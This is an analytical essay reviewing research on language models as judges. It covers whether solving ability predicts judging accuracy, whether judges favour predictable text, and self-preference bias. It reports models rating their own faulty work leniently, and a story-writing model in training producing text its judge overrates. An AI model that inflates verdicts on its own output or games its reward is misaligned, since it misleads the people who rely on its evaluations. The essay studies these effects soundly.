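Models that answer better can be better judges overall even if no model judges better on the questions it can answer. Suppose three models answer 60%, 75% and 90% of questions correctly, and return the right verdict on 70%, 80% and 90% of answers. Answering ability predicts judging ability perfectly across the three. But each model could still judge equally well on the questions it can and can't answer, in which case knowing the answer wouldn't help it judge. Conversely, each model could judge better on the questions it can answer even if the models that answer best aren't the best judges overall.

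### How JudgeBench compares solving with judging

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* on the idea that a model that answers a question correctly on only some attempts will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They took exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept only the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and paired one of each. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style offers little clue as to which is right. GPT-4o-mini helped remove answers that had failed the automatic check only because of their formatting. This left 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

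Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and opposite verdicts count as an error. A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would therefore score 25%, not 50%. In 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 75.4%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3%, GPT-4o 56.6% and Claude 3 Haiku 33.1%. (The best judges of 2026 score above 90%, including Kimi-K3 at 93.5% in tests by Cao and colleagues.)

Tan and colleagues then asked four of the models to solve the same problems:

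| Model | Solves | Judges | Maths: solves | Maths: judges | Coding: solves | Coding: judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 67.9% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

(Llama's solving score in maths corrects an apparent swap with its reasoning score. The printed 63.27% isn't a whole number of 56 problems.)

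The four models rank in the same order at solving and judging, and Tan and colleagues call the two abilities "highly correlated". But with only four models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24. The prompt also makes a correlation more likely, because it instructs the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two candidates.

A rough calculation shows how much of the result this could explain. Suppose a judge solves the problem afresh for each verdict, picks the matching candidate if its solution is right, and guesses otherwise. If it solves a share $s$ of the problems, its chance of being right in both orders is about

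$$\left(\frac{1+s}{2}\right)^2.$$

This gives 68% for Claude, 62% for Llama, 60% for GPT-4o and 49% for Gemini, all within about five points of their real scores. So the overall link between answering well and judging well is roughly what we'd expect if the judges were mostly solving the problems again.

The calculation fails for coding, where it predicts a score of 67% for Gemini. Gemini scored 26%, about the same as guessing at random. Two correct programs can look very different, so a judge's own program is probably a poor reference for judging someone else's. In maths, GPT-4o and Gemini judged much better than the calculation predicts, perhaps because they could spot a faulty step without finding the solution themselves.

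Training can also improve judging separately from answering. Skywork's judges, Llama 3.1 models fine-tuned for judging, outscored the original models by 12.6 points at 8B and 5.1 points at 70B. A developer who knew only how well the original models answered questions would have missed this improvement.

The pairs are also biased against the model that wrote them. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's judging accuracy fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. This fits their premise that a model has trouble judging answers to questions it answers inconsistently. GPT-4o, however, did slightly better on its own pairs (56.6%) than on Claude's (53.9%). Tan and colleagues attribute this to Claude's stronger reasoning, which makes its mistakes harder to spot.

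### Similar answerers, very different judges

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) reached a less encouraging result in *MR-GSM8K*, which builds on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their benchmark has 2,999 solutions to original and modified problems, and about half of the solutions are wrong. A judge must decide whether each solution is correct, find the first faulty step and explain the fault. A solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning counts as wrong.

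DeepSeek-V2 and Claude 3 Sonnet were close to GPT-4 at solving GSM8K problems, but on the judging benchmark they scored 29.8 and 23.5, while GPT-4-Turbo scored 50.5. Some models trained for mathematics failed completely at judging. WizardMath accepted nearly every solution, right or wrong. Zeng, Chen and colleagues think it had overfitted to the format of GSM8K answers.

Claude scored low partly because of its threshold for calling a solution correct. Without examples, it accepted only 35% of correct solutions and rejected 90% of wrong ones. With three worked examples in the prompt, it accepted 88% of correct solutions but rejected only 45% of wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy rose only from about 62% to 67%, compared with 81% for GPT-4-Turbo without examples.

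This doesn't contradict JudgeBench. The models' GSM8K scores were already high and close together, so one can't infer much from them about differences in judging. On JudgeBench, the four models' solving accuracy ranged more widely, from 40% to 65%.

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced LLMBar, says that the underlying model largely determines a judge's accuracy. But it didn't measure how well the judges could carry out the instructions themselves, and it compared only five models, as *ReIFE* (2024) points out. LLMBar does show that a task can be easy to do but hard to judge. In many of its pairs, the good answer comes from a weak 7B model, and the bad one is more polished but answers a slightly different instruction. ChatGPT did worse than chance on the hardest part of the benchmark, but the researchers had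 used ChatGPT to select those pairs. The best GPT-4 judge scored 82.8%, while human experts agreed with each other 95% of the time.

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) reports the largest comparison between models. GPT-4o ranked 15 models as answerers by comparing their answers with those of a baseline model. The 15 models then judged the same pairs of answers and were ranked as judges by their agreement with GPT-4o. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.97 on Arena-Hard, a set of mostly technical requests, and 0.84 on the more open-ended AlpacaEval.

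Those figures exclude pairs on which GPT-4o's verdict changed when the order was swapped, which were more than half of the total. With all pairs included, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.74. Both rankings also used GPT-4o's judgments as the standard, so a model with similar preferences would score higher on both.

To check the result against people's preferences, Liu and colleagues compared the judging scores of 23 models with their positions on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. The correlation was 0.86 when judging was scored against GPT-4o's labels and 0.89 when it was scored against Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. This is good evidence that better answerers tend to be better judges, at least among models ranging from a 2B Gemma to Gemini 2.0 Flash.

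Answering well is much weaker evidence of judging well when choosing among strong models. For the ten models highest on the leaderboard, the published answering and judging scores have correlations of only about 0.36 and 0.47, depending on which set of labels is used to score the judges. Qwen2.5-72B ranked tenth of these at answering but third at judging under either set. The choice of labels can also change how judges rank. Mistral Small did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored against GPT-4o's labels, but worse when scored against Claude's.

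### Do judges do better on questions they can answer?

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied the relationship between answering and judging within each of 11 judge models, across 21 tasks. The tasks were 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, three sets of school mathematics problems and four sets of chatbot comparisons, with 100 questions each. Three generators, all smaller than the largest judge, answered the questions. Each judge answered the same questions and then marked the generators' answers correct or incorrect, one at a time.

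On the chatbot tasks, even the one called MT-Bench Writing, "answering" meant choosing the better of two chatbot replies, and "judging" meant checking another model's choice. These results therefore compare two kinds of judging.

Knowing the answer appeared to help judges a lot. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 of 0.89 as a judge on questions it had answered correctly and 0.33 on the rest. All 11 judges did better on questions they had answered correctly, on each of the three main datasets.

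But a judge could show such a gap without using any knowledge. Suppose it accepts every answer, and a share $p$ of the answers is correct. It never rejects a correct answer, so its F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{2p + (1-p)} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

The questions that a judge can answer tend to be easy, so the generators get most of them right too. A judge that accepts every answer would have an F1 of 0.95 on these questions if 90% of the generators' answers were correct, and 0.57 on the questions it can't answer if only 40% were correct. Llama's scores of 0.89 and 0.33 are what this judge would get if the generators were right on 80% of the first group and 20% of the second.

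On the three main datasets, the real judges all marked too many answers as correct. The excess was 11 to 22 percentage points on MMLU-Pro and 23 to 36 on MT-Bench Writing.

To allow for this, Lin and colleagues recorded three yes-or-no facts about each item: whether the judge answered the question correctly ($G$), whether its verdict was right ($J$), and whether the generator's answer was correct ($A$). They then calculated the partial correlation between $G$ and $J$, which removes the part that $A$ can explain:

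$$r_{GJ \mid A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\, r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{GA}^2)(1 - r_{JA}^2)}}.$$

Each $r$ on the right is an ordinary correlation between two of the facts. If the generator's correctness fully accounts for the link between answering and judging, the result is zero.

The 11 judges and three main datasets gave 33 partial correlations. Of these, 25 were below 0.3 and the remaining eight were between 0.3 and 0.5. The other datasets gave similar results. Lin and colleagues conclude that judging ability is "largely independent" of the ability to generate answers.

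### What a correlation below 0.3 can hide

That conclusion is too strong, partly because correlations between yes-or-no facts often can't reach 1. Suppose a judge answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and gives the right verdict on 85. Even if it misjudges all five questions that it couldn't answer, it must also misjudge ten that it could. The highest possible correlation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.05}{0.95 \times 0.15}} \approx 0.55.$$

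A correlation of 0.3 would then be more than half of the maximum. Partial correlations have a different limit, but unequal rates also limit them. The effect is strongest on the school mathematics problems, where some judges answered almost everything correctly. Mistral Medium 3 got every question right on one set, so its correlation there is undefined, although the paper lists it as zero.

This can't explain the correlations on MMLU-Pro, which ranged from 0.13 to 0.29. Its questions are harder, so the judges missed more of them. If a judge answers 70% of questions correctly and gives the right verdict on 80%, the correlation between the two could be as high as 0.76.

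A bigger problem is that knowledge may help with wrong answers but not with right ones, and a single correlation blends the two. Take an imaginary judge that can answer 700 of 1,000 questions:

| | Generator is right | Generator is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge can answer | 560 items, 95% judged correctly | 140 items, 60% judged correctly |
| Judge can't answer | 90 items, 95% judged correctly | 210 items, 20% judged correctly |

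This judge accepts nearly all correct answers, whether or not it knows them. But knowing the correct answer raises its chance of catching a wrong one from 20% to 60%. The correlations are $r_{GJ} = 0.48$, $r_{GA} = 0.48$ and $r_{JA} = 0.64$, which give a partial correlation of about 0.25. That value would be typical of Lin and colleagues' MMLU-Pro results, even though this judge's knowledge greatly affects how well it catches wrong answers.

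Some evidence suggests that real judges behave this way with correct answers. In the trivia experiment by Oh and colleagues, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 accepted correct answers about equally often whether or not they had answered the question correctly themselves. The counts for wrong answers cover only questions the judge could answer, so they can't confirm the pattern for wrong answers.

Models that answer a question correctly don't reliably judge answers to it correctly. In the same experiment, GPT-4 failed to accept about 7.7% of its own correct answers. On MMLU-Pro, Lin and colleagues' judges often accepted wrong answers to questions the judges themselves had answered correctly.

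### Showing the judge its own answer

Lin and colleagues found that judges make better use of their knowledge when the prompt includes the answer they gave earlier, before seeing the generator's answer. The ordinary prompt already told the judge to solve the question before giving a verdict. Adding the judge's earlier answer raised the partial correlation by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 correlations then exceeded 0.5.

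Zheng and colleagues also found that solving the question within the verdict is less effective than solving it beforehand. This is probably because the judge can already see the answer it is judging, and that answer influences its working.

A higher correlation between answering correctly and judging correctly doesn't necessarily mean better verdicts. If a judge compares each answer with its own, it will be right whenever its own answer is right, but will reject correct answers whenever its own is wrong. Both effects raise the correlation, but the mistaken rejections don't improve the judging.

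On MMLU-Pro, the method raised the judges' scores on wrong answers from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97 for questions they had answered correctly themselves. It made their judging worse on questions they had got wrong. Overall, it helped only judges that could answer more than about half of the questions, a threshold that Lin and colleagues expect to vary between datasets.

When each model judges with its own answer as a reference, answering accuracy becomes a much better guide to which model to use as a judge. The reference probably helps less when a question has many good answers. Zeng, Yu and colleagues found that on the hardest part of LLMBar, giving GPT-4 its own answer as a reference raised its judging accuracy only from 80.8% to 82.6%.

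### Judging and producing the same sentences

Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested 14 models on three language tasks, using the same items for judging and producing:

- **False assumptions.** A good reply to "How old is the current king of France?" points out that there is no such king. The models judged whether replies to German political questions had accepted or rejected a false assumption. Their scores for producing replies came from earlier studies, which covered only three of the models.
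- **Word choice.** The models chose between words such as "the" and "a" in short German stories, or judged whether a completed sentence was appropriate. "A sun", for example, sounds odd because there is only one.
- **Deduction.** The models judged whether a conclusion followed from some statements, or supplied a missing colour that made it follow.

Sieker and Zarrieß then asked whether a right judgment predicted a right production on the same item:

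$$\Delta = \Pr[\text{produced correctly} \mid \text{judged correctly}] - \Pr[\text{produced correctly} \mid \text{judged wrongly}].$$

If the two abilities went together, $\Delta$ would be well above zero. The table gives accuracy at each role and $\Delta$ in percentage points for seven of the models:

| Model | Words: judges | Words: produces | Words: Δ | Deduction: judges | Deduction: produces | Deduction: Δ |
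|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 100% | 0.0 | 100% | 100% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 97% | −2.8 | 41% | 69% | +47.7 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 67% | −35.6 | 47% | 50% | +78.1 |
| Phi-4-14B | 92% | 75% | −21.8 | 45% | 48% | +94.9 |
| M-Prometheus-14B | 80% | 64% | −35.4 | 43% | 44% | +98.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 100% | 78% | – | 54% | 57% | −38.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 60% | −30.0 | 56% | 48% | −54.8 |

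(The dashes mark cases where a model judged every item correctly, so there was nothing to compare.)

On word choice, a model was usually less likely to write the correct word on items it judged correctly. This seems to come from a tendency to write "a". When the story called for "the", most models recognized that "a" was wrong in a finished sentence but often wrote it themselves. When the story called for "a", many wrote it almost every time but were sometimes worse at recognizing a wrong "the" than a wrong "a". Combining the two kinds of item produces a negative correlation between judging and writing correctly, even though a model may have learned the rule.

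The deduction figures are probably not strong evidence in either direction. Apart from GPT-5, no model judged more than 56% of the deductions correctly, and guessing would get about half right. A judge that labels nearly every item "true" will be right almost only on items whose conclusion does follow. If those items are also easier to complete, $\Delta$ will be large and positive. For a judge that nearly always answers "false", it will be large and negative. The large values may therefore reflect which label a model favours rather than a connection between its ability to answer and its ability to judge.

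Formatting also affected the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a readable verdict on only 5% of the deductions, and its judging accuracy was 5%.

On false assumptions, the results depended on the model. A correct judgment raised GPT-4o's chance of a correct reply by 94 percentage points on one dataset and 56 on the other, but lowered Llama-8B's by 16 and 17. With only three models, it isn't clear whether the difference comes from ability.

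Someone choosing a judge needs to know whether a model that answers well will also judge well. On word choice, GPT-4o correctly judged every item it had completed wrongly, so those mistakes would have been a poor reason to reject it as a judge. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time but misjudged 14% and 18% of the items, respectively.

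## Why fluent or creative writers are not thereby good judges

A model that can answer a question can compare other answers with its own. Skill at writing helps a judge less, because a fluent explanation can be wrong and a story has no correct version. The training that makes a model fluent might even make it a worse judge, if it also makes the model favour familiar text.

### Probable, correct and original text

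A language model learns to write by learning which tokens are likely to come next. Its average surprise at a text of $n$ tokens is

$$s = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \Pr(x_i \mid x_0, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

If the model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the average surprise $s$ is 1.04 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Many papers instead report perplexity, which is $e^s$, or about 2.8 here. Both are low for predictable text.

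Predictable text may be wrong, and it is rarely original. After "It was a dark and", the words "stormy night" are very probable because so many people have written them. Improbable text isn't necessarily original in any useful sense, since random words are less probable than any good story.

Suppose a judge scores a text by its quality $v$ minus some multiple of its surprise $s$, or $v - \lambda s$. A correct but awkward explanation has a quality of 8 and a surprise of 2.5, while a smooth explanation with a mistake has a quality of 7 and a surprise of 1.5. If $\lambda$ is 0, the correct explanation wins by 8 to 7. If $\lambda$ is 2, the smooth explanation wins by 4 to 3, despite its mistake.

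Such a judge would also tend to favour its own writing. If the judge writes texts with distribution $p$ and another model writes them with distribution $g$, the judge's expected total surprise is

$$H(p) \;\text{ for its own texts,} \qquad H(g) + \text{KL}(g \,\|\, p) \;\text{ for the other model's.}$$

$H$ measures how varied a model's writing is. The KL term, which is never negative, measures how much the two models' distributions differ. If both models write equally varied text, the other model's text will be at least as surprising to the judge, on average, as its own, and more surprising if the two write differently. This doesn't require the judge to recognise its own text.

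All of this depends on $\lambda$ being above zero. Learning to write doesn't guarantee that, so only experiments can show whether a text's probability affects the verdict.

### The familiarity explanation of 2024

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour their own answers because they favour familiar text. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena in which a person had voted between two models' responses. Eight models then judged pairs that included one of their own responses. The bias score is

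$$\Pr[\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{voter did}] - \Pr[\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{voter did}].$$

GPT-4 had the highest score. It agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own responses but only 42.5% of the votes against them, a difference of 0.52. In one case, a user asked for a list of "the blue items". GPT-4 explained that it couldn't see any objects before listing some, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. The voter chose GPT-3.5's response, but GPT-4, as the judge, chose its own.

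However, even a perfect judge can get a high score on this measure if votes are noisy. Suppose GPT-4's response is better in 95% of pairs, and voters pick the worse response 10% of the time. Voters then choose the other response in 14% of all pairs, but in only 4.5% of all pairs is it actually better. A perfect judge would agree with about 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 32% of the votes against it, for a bias of 0.67. In the real data, voters chose GPT-4's response in about 88% of the pairs used to calculate its bias score of 0.52, so some of that score may come from noise.

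Wataoka and colleagues also calculated the perplexity of each response for six open models. Most of the judges favoured the more predictable, lower-perplexity response, and four did so more strongly than the voters. When the difference in perplexity was the same, whether one of the responses was their own made little difference to most judges. The researchers concluded that self-preference is a preference for familiar text.

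The evidence for this has two weaknesses. It omits GPT-4, the most biased judge, because GPT-4's perplexities weren't available. Noise in human votes also makes people look less responsive to perplexity than they are, so a less noisy judge with the same taste would seem to rely on perplexity more than people do.

A later test suggests that familiarity is only part of the explanation. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the judge M-Prometheus-14B compared answers in English and Chinese. The correlation between its preferences and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in those preferences. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

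### Training changed the writing more than the taste

If fluency training made judges prefer predictable text, this preference should grow as training proceeds. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) looked for this growth in two families of open 7B models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Both start with a base model, then add supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Zephyr ends there, while OLMo-2 adds a final stage of reinforcement learning.

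Each of the seven models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. The stories became more predictable after training. The other family's base model scored each story, and surprisal per token was 7.0% to 9.2% lower for the trained OLMo-2 models than for their base model, and 24% to 25% lower for the trained Zephyr models than for theirs. Nearly all of this drop came with SFT.

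Stories from later training stages were also easier for each family's final model to predict, relative to its base model. The order was base, SFT, DPO for all ten prompts in both families. Part of this pattern is built into the method, because a model easily predicts its own stories. But OLMo-2's SFT and DPO stories follow the same order, even though neither scoring model wrote them.

Each model then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers simply read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" after a phrase such as "The more creative response is Response". They averaged over both orders and fitted

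$$p_x = a + b\,(s_x - s_y) + c\,(\ln \ell_x - \ln \ell_y),$$

where $p_x$ is the probability of choosing story $x$ over story $y$, $s$ is surprise and $\ell$ is length. A negative $b$ means that the judge prefers the more predictable story. If training shaped the judge's taste as it shaped the writing, $b$ would fall.

The researchers also checked that each model could judge at all, by asking it to choose between a story and the same words in random order. A model passed if it chose the story in at least 80% of 60 pairs.

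| Judge | $b$ for "better" | $b$ for "creative" | Real story chosen as "better" | Real story chosen as "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −0.057 | −0.096 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −0.048 | −0.058 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −0.064 | −0.051 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −0.069 | −0.054 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | +0.024 | +0.040 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | +0.023 | +0.052 | 88% | 13% |
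| Zephyr DPO | +0.076 | +0.120 | 98% | 40% |

The judges' preference for predictable stories barely changed. With the "better" question, the biggest change in the expected direction was OLMo-2's, from −0.057 to −0.069. The stories in an average pair differed by 0.40 nats, so that change shifts the judge's choice by about half a percentage point.

The study used ten prompts, too few to rule out a somewhat larger effect. Nik Khah and Bahreini put the upper limit at 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the widest pairs. The OLMo-2 base judge's preference for predictable stories was about 2.3 points, so training might have doubled it without the study detecting the change.

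The signs of the slopes also mean little. Every pair contained stories from two different training stages, and later stages produce more predictable stories. A judge that seems to prefer unpredictable stories may just prefer stories from earlier stages. When the researchers controlled for stage, using only longer stories, several of OLMo-2's slopes changed sign.

Length mattered more after training, though not always in the same direction. When judges were asked which story was more creative, $c$ rose from 0.005 to 0.108 in OLMo-2 and from 0.121 to 0.202 in Zephyr. A story twice as long as its rival therefore gained about 0.3 points with OLMo-2's base judge and 7.5 points with its final one. When judges were asked which story was better, Zephyr's preference for longer stories also grew (0.071 to 0.175), but OLMo-2 already favoured shorter stories and came to favour them more (−0.069 to −0.158).

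The judges also became more sensitive to order. With the "creative" question, the average difference between a judge's probabilities in the two orders rose from 0.15 to 0.37 in OLMo-2. In Zephyr, it fell from 0.15 to 0.12 at the SFT stage, then rose to 0.21.

When asked which story was "more creative", both base models passed the scrambled-story check, but every trained model failed. Most of the trained models tended to answer "A" regardless of the order of the stories. Zephyr's SFT judge instead chose the scrambled story 87% of the time. It put 99% of its probability on the two answer letters, so it was following the answer format. Using the model's own chat template didn't help, but replacing "more creative" with "better" did.

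Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that this judge treats "creative" as "unusual", whether or not the text is good. The judge could still choose sensibly between real stories. For example, it preferred a story about a silver pitcher to one that repeated its prompt and stopped mid-sentence.

These models are small and fairly old, so the scrambled-story result is better evidence about vague criteria and weak judges than about current frontier models. The researchers cut stories off at 220 tokens, which may have affected the results on length. None of the judges reliably detected when a story answered a different prompt. No judge evaluated stories from its own model family, so the study doesn't test self-preference.

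### Predictable stories may be better stories

To separate predictability from training stage, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make pairs of equally good stories from Zephyr's final model alone. Asking the model for an improbable story didn't make its stories less predictable. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 did, but some of the stories didn't make sense. In one, a map showed a river, but in the next line the river hadn't existed for centuries.

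The researchers also tried pairing ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. In four of the pairs that differed most, two of the less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence. Across both methods, the two authors, who didn't know which story was which, preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs.

Eight pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but they show why a preference for low perplexity isn't automatically a bias. When the writer is weak, the less predictable story may be incoherent, and a good judge should then prefer the more predictable one.

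### Is creative work easier to judge than to write?

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) extend the search argument to creative work, where they expect judging to have an even bigger advantage over generating. Creative work has to be both good and new, which makes the search harder because the writer must move away from familiar solutions without losing quality.

The demand for novelty makes judging harder too. To tell whether a plot is new, a judge has to know existing plots and recognize them even when the names and setting differ. It must also distinguish novelty from nonsense, which Zephyr's SFT judge failed to do.

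Motwani and colleagues had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B write several stories for a prompt, compare every pair and keep the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2 preferred the selected stories to single attempts more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8B model.

For two drafts, they prove that the expected gain in quality from letting the judge choose is

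$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|\Delta|\,\bigl(k - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality between the drafts and $k$ is the chance that the judge picks the better one. If drafts differ by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the judge is right 60% of the time, the gain is 0.02. As with the gaps that Saunders and colleagues measured, a positive result requires only that the judge beat chance.

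Even a weak signal can help in training, where a model can use it thousands of times. Motwani and colleagues kept a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B as the judge and trained another copy on its verdicts. The judge compared stories on one criterion at a time, and the researchers gradually introduced 13 criteria, from following the prompt to originality. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, and on average they preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence that a small model can judge stories well enough to improve its own writing.

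This result took careful design. With a fixed rubric and absolute scores, the reward kept rising after the stories stopped improving, and some stories contained stray symbols mid-sentence. Training on a single criterion improved overall story quality for about 100 steps and then made it worse. A writer model in training can evidently produce text that its judge overrates.

Agreement with human ratings of creativity can be much weaker. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had five people and seven models rate 200 short Persian literary texts, many only a sentence long. People wrote half of the texts, and GPT-3.5 wrote the other half. The table shows the average correlation between a judge's scores and the human average.

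| Quality | Human-written texts | Model-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Overall creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Fluency (variety of ideas) | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The judges included GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all capable writers when they were released. Giving them rated examples, combining their votes or having them debate did not consistently improve their judgments. Asking them to compare each text with a reference text made them less reliable. Simple statistics, such as the variety of words in a text, matched or beat the best judge on originality, elaboration and fluency.

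Newer models might do better, and longer texts in English would probably be easier to judge. The ratings used only three levels, and disagreement among the human raters would also lower the correlations. The low correlations for attractiveness may therefore be due as much to the task as to the judges.

These results are compatible with those of Motwani and colleagues. A correlation of 0.2 to 0.4 is better than chance, so it could help a model choose between its drafts over many attempts, but it is far too low for deciding which of two particular poems should win a prize.

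### When judges favour their own work

A strong writer will often be right to prefer its own work, so a test for self-preference needs an independent measure of quality. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used tasks where a program can check each requirement. They measured how often a judge wrongly marked a failed requirement as met, then divided the rate for its own work by the average rate for unrelated models' work. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

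On programming problems, GPT-5 wrongly marked as passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed, compared with 1.9% for programs by unrelated models, a ratio of 20. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 30% and 17%, a ratio of 1.8. Part of GPT-5's higher ratio arises because stronger programmers make mistakes that are harder to spot. But when GPT-5 was compared with three models of similar ability, using only tests that both programs had failed, the ratio was still between 5.5 and 12.3.

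Self-preference was much weaker on other tasks. On simple instructions, such as "no commas", 11 of 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. On medical conversations, where a panel of judges supplied the reference verdicts, ratios ranged from 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.54 for GPT-5. Several judges were stricter with their own work than with other models'.

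Familiarity doesn't fully explain the results. Among the programs that the nine open judges found most predictable, their own still had a ratio of 1.48. The ratio was 1.88 for programs they recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. A model that misreads a problem may write a faulty program and then accept it because of the same misreading. This would look like self-preference even if style played no part.

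Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to separate style from belief. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave their reasons, then judged their own answers against those of other models. The important cases were those where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

Replacing two words of the judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise the answer as its own and less likely to prefer it. The same kind of replacement had much less effect when the judge was comparing two other models' answers, so a loss of quality probably doesn't explain the change.

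LLM judges seem to prefer their own answers partly because they agree with them, not only because of their style. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the competing answer in its own words, which should have removed the bias if style were the only cause. Self-preference increased instead. Hiding the author can't solve this, because a judge has to use its beliefs about what is correct.

Style also affected the three stronger models. When the researchers swapped the reasoning, attaching the judge's own to the competitor's correct option and the competitor's to the judge's wrong option, these models chose the correct option more often. Familiar reasoning could evidently outweigh their original choice.

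### Human work and narrow criteria

Current models can also undervalue human work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work.

This result is troubling for anyone who wants a model to decide whether its own work is good enough. The models may have favoured their work because it was theirs, or they may have missed what made the human work better, since they also struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks. Asking them to compare the same human work with other models' output would help to tell the two explanations apart.

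Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, found almost no self-preference in a different setting. Models read a packet of documents about a fictional military crisis and wrote a planning brief. GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 then checked the briefs against pass-or-fail requirements written by experts. For two judges, the self-preference of the first is

$$\bigl(S_1^{\text{own}} - S_2^{\text{own}}\bigr) - \bigl(S_1^{\text{others}} - S_2^{\text{others}}\bigr),$$

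where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the judges' average scores, "own" means briefs by the first judge's model family, and a perfect brief scores 1. If the first judge gives its own family 0.55 and the second gives it 0.50, while they give the other families 0.46 and 0.42, the excess is 0.01. The real values ranged from −0.029 to +0.005, so the judges were, if anything, slightly stricter with their own families.

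This result may differ from GPT-5's on programming mainly because the judge's task was different. A judge has to work out what a program does and may repeat its own mistake, but with a brief it only has to check whether the text makes a particular point. Objective criteria alone can't explain the difference, since the programming tests were objective too.

The result doesn't contradict Hong's, because *MA-Bench* had no briefs by human planners. The formula would also miss a general preference for model-written text if all the judges shared it.

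hamel.dev's *Can I use the same model* (2025), part of a guide for practitioners, says that developers can usually use the same model to do a task and to judge the results. The judge has a different and narrower task, typically a yes-or-no decision. The important measures are its true positive and true negative rates on human-labelled examples that the developer didn't use to refine it. The guide recommends trying another model if those rates stay low.

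This is sensible advice for monitoring one system, because human labels will show whether the judge is too generous, whatever the cause. Comparing several systems requires separate rates for each. Suppose two models, one of which is also the judge, are both right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers from either. If it rejects 80% of the other model's wrong answers but only 60% of its own, it will report 80% accuracy for the other model and 84% for itself. Pooling the labels would give a true negative rate of 70% and hide the fact that the four-point lead comes from the judge's leniency toward its own wrong answers.

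## When a small judge is enough

Some judging tasks require the judge to solve the problem itself, which small models often can't do. A developer can avoid this by putting the information the judge lacks in the prompt, usually as a reference answer, or by training the judge to give one particular kind of verdict.

### Matching instead of checking

Chandak and colleagues measured how much a reference answer helps language models grade answers to the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions, and a program that compares mathematical expressions determined which answers were correct. Language models then graded the same answers. Some saw only the question and Qwen's answer, while others also saw the reference answer and had to say whether the two answers matched.

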